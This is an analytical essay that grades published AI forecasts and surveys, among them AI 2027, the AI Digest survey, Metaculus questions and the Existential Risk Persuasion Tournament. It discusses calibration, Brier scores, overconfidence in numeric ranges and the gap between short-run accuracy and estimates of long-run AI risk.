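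GPT-5-Pro's probabilities for the ten State of AI forecasts, covered in the first section, added up to 3.1, which is the number of successes to expect if they were right. The grades for 2026 show two full hits, and chance could easily explain that difference. If partials also count as successes, the total is seven, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the model's probabilities were right and the events were independent. Whether the probabilities look reasonable or far too low therefore depends on whether partials count.

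Many of the missed forecasts came true late. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. That happened in about 2022. They rightly accept this as a miss, because a reader planning for 2019 would have prepared for the wrong year. In the reports up to 2024, forecasts about industry, such as what companies would build, scored 75% with half credit, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%.

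Toews's ten predictions for 2025 divide evenly into five right and five wrong, again without probabilities.

*AI 2027* was scored by its own authors using a different method, which estimated how fast the world was moving compared with their scenario. They put progress on their quantitative predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace and found most of the qualitative ones on schedule. They averaged the quantitative results by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

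Errors in the original forecasts complicate the grading further. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. For tasks that systems complete 80% of the time, progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph first published with the scenario, but 104% of the pace on a corrected version. The authors had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. One of them acknowledged in the comments at AI Futures Project that the scenario's forecast of this speed-up had "arguably" been graded too harshly as a result. None of these figures measures calibration, because a scenario is a single path with no probability attached.

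### Yes-or-no forecasts with probabilities

The AI Digest survey for 2025 comes closer to the subject of risk. The 421 respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. Epoch AI reports the median answers:

| Risk area | Rating change | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
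| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

The mean score for the three settled forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But if the probabilities were right and the events independent, there was a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise, so the result doesn't prove the forecasts were miscalibrated. All three ratings also came from one company applying one framework, so they are even weaker evidence than three separate events would be.

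The fourth question was void because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. If the terms had counted a removed category as "no", the mean would have been 0.233, better than always saying 50%. Counting it as "yes" would have made the mean 0.283.

The weapons rating was the biggest surprise. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons, and some expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report an increase. A higher rating is a company's judgement of what a model might make possible, not an incident, and companies sometimes raise their safeguards as a precaution. A commenter on the *AI 2027* grading pointed out that Anthropic had tightened its protections because it "could not rule out" the need for them.

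Metaculus staff have analysed a much larger set of 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, on which more than 2,000 users made forecasts. The questions range from laws to company strategy, so the results mostly reflect forecasts of AI progress and related developments. The community's forecast had a mean Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. The two forecasts have skill scores of 17% and 27% relative to always forecasting 50%.

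Staff then simulated the score, assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right. The simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the data are consistent with perfect calibration but don't confirm it. The scores also average over each question's whole life, which makes the forecasters look better than they would if scored only on January forecasts, as in an annual report. One reader noted the conflict of interest in a platform assessing itself and asked for the data and code.

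An earlier outside analysis covered 41 of the platform's yes-or-no AI questions, using forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life. The community's probabilities implied about 17.5 developments, but only 11 happened. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, 11 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time. The Brier score did not reveal this problem. It was 0.203, almost exactly what would be expected if the same probabilities were calibrated, because the errors cancelled out in the total squared error.

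Individuals can publish probabilities too. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, listed ten tasks in January 2026 on her blog. She gave AI systems an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed them in August. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Three other cases were less clear:

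- Could AI organise a child's birthday party? The two AI models she used as assistants disagreed, and she called it unclear.
- Could it make a simple visual novel, a kind of story-based game, from a one-paragraph prompt? Both models thought this was probably true already.
- Could it write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal? AI had produced new proofs, but critics doubted that it could explain them well enough. Cotra considered the forecast beaten "in spirit".

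If nothing else changed by December and a judge ruled "yes" on the party and the game and "no" on the paper, the forecaster's Brier score would be 0.10. With the opposite rulings, it would be 0.28. A calibrated forecaster with those probabilities should expect 0.16, so these three rulings could make her look very good or worse than a coin flip.

### Ranges for numbers

The clearest sign of overconfidence comes from a survey whose questions have not yet been settled. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One was what percentage of the other participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Carlini (2025) found that at most half of the respondents' intervals could contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

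A scorer can sometimes tell before the answer is known that fewer than 90% of the ranges will contain it. Suppose three people give the ranges 10–40%, 35–60% and 55–90%. No value falls inside all three, so at least one person must be wrong. With hundreds of ranges, the scorer can find the value that the most ranges contain. On the contest question, even that value lay outside half of the ranges, so coverage could not have reached 90% whatever the answer was. Forecasters could have avoided this by giving wider ranges, since anyone was free to answer "0–100%".

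A single question could be an unlucky exception. But if everyone were calibrated, 10% of the ranges would miss on average, so in the long run at least half the ranges could miss on no more than one question in five. Carlini describes the overconfidence as consistent across all the questions, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But he gives the exact limit for only one of them, and his readers are not a random sample of forecasters.

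Some respondents also seemed to underestimate existing AI, giving ranges for the contest that ended below 50% when an existing model could probably already beat half of the field. But on the question closest to incidents, about deaths and damage caused by AI, people who allowed for a million deaths or a trillion dollars in damage also allowed for none.

Most of these questions can't be settled before their deadlines. Carlini suggested he might begin settling the clear cases in 2026, but scoring only those would favour people who predicted early or obvious change.

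On 88 settled numeric questions about AI, the Metaculus community had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.096 (lower is better), against 0.172 for someone who treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. That is better than its performance on yes-or-no questions, but the baseline is very easy to beat. The forecast that had improved on the community's for yes-or-no questions did slightly worse than the community here, with a score of 0.103. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the numeric questions with the worst scores, and that making its forecasts more extreme added to the overconfidence.

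In the earlier outside count, only two of 16 numeric outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do this badly about once in 500 times. Eight outcomes suggested faster or less safe AI development than expected and eight suggested slower or safer development, so the ranges were too narrow rather than shifted in one direction.

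### Overconfidence, bias or wording

The case for a steady bias in one direction is weaker, because the direction keeps changing. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. None of the AI results it highlights concerns an incident. The probabilities given to what happened on four AI benchmarks, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, were low:

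| Benchmark outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a product about 65 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters. That ratio exaggerates the experts' advantage, because all four outcomes reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected the world to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

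More recent forecasts about AI itself have been too high in some cases and too low in others. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, respondents expected 62% and the result was 82%. Cotra wrote in a January post on Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts had been too high for most benchmarks. By August 2026 she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Making her 2026 forecasts more cautious to correct for 2025 would have made them less accurate.

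Revenue is an exception, since AI Digest's respondents and Cotra both guessed far too low for 2025. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion by December, and they reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the question, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If respondents reached $16 billion by multiplying the starting figure by 3.4, the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion and removed 40% of the error. Forecasters of incident counts can make the same mistake if they start from an incomplete year.

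Overconfidence is the best-supported diagnosis for numeric ranges, so a forecaster with no record of her own should start by widening them. The track records for yes-or-no forecasts don't support any general correction. The Metaculus community expected too many developments in one set of questions, while the tournament's participants gave too little probability to rapid AI progress. Question wording matters most on short lists, where one voided question or three doubtful cases can change the verdict on a forecaster. Hardly any record exists for incident counts beyond the modellers' four forecasts, which were all too low.

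Simple methods are also hard to beat. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not outperform a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited both formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend formula. An author who predicts next year's incident count should therefore publish the trend formula's prediction alongside her own.

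### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can cheaply produce hundreds of incident forecasts, which would help with the shortage of data if their probabilities were reliable. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat teams of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one margin was small enough to be luck. The professionals were still ahead of individual systems in May 2026. The questions in these comparisons were general, and few were about AI incidents.

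Adjusting the systems' log-odds by the method described earlier improved their mean Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, so their original probabilities were miscalibrated in a way that a simple formula could partly correct. Some researchers have reported that AI systems already match superforecasters, but mostly from tests on questions whose answers were already known. A system can do well on such a test because the answers have leaked into its training data or search results. Forecasts published before the year begins avoid this problem.

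### From next year to the next decade

The tournament was partly designed to test whether these records can help readers decide whose long-run warnings to trust. Researchers divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

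This is evidence against choosing a long-run estimate by its author's short-run score, but it doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting. With only 38 settled questions, luck accounts for part of each person's score, which would weaken any real correlation. The questions also covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, so a participant with good judgement about AI could still have a poor overall score.

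Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project observes that respondents were roughly right about benchmarks and gave a median date of 2030 for such machines, but that it would be naive to infer that the world is on track for 2030. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They differ on how closely benchmark progress tracks progress towards human-level AI, and correct benchmark predictions wouldn't settle the question.

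Accuracy on annual incident counts likewise does not establish accuracy on long-run catastrophe estimates. A forecaster may predict the number of recorded deepfake scams very accurately without knowing anything about whether people could regain control of a powerful system. Cotra put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control in 2026 at 0.5%. If none occurs by 31 December, that outcome will favour her estimate over one of 5% by less than 1.05 to one.
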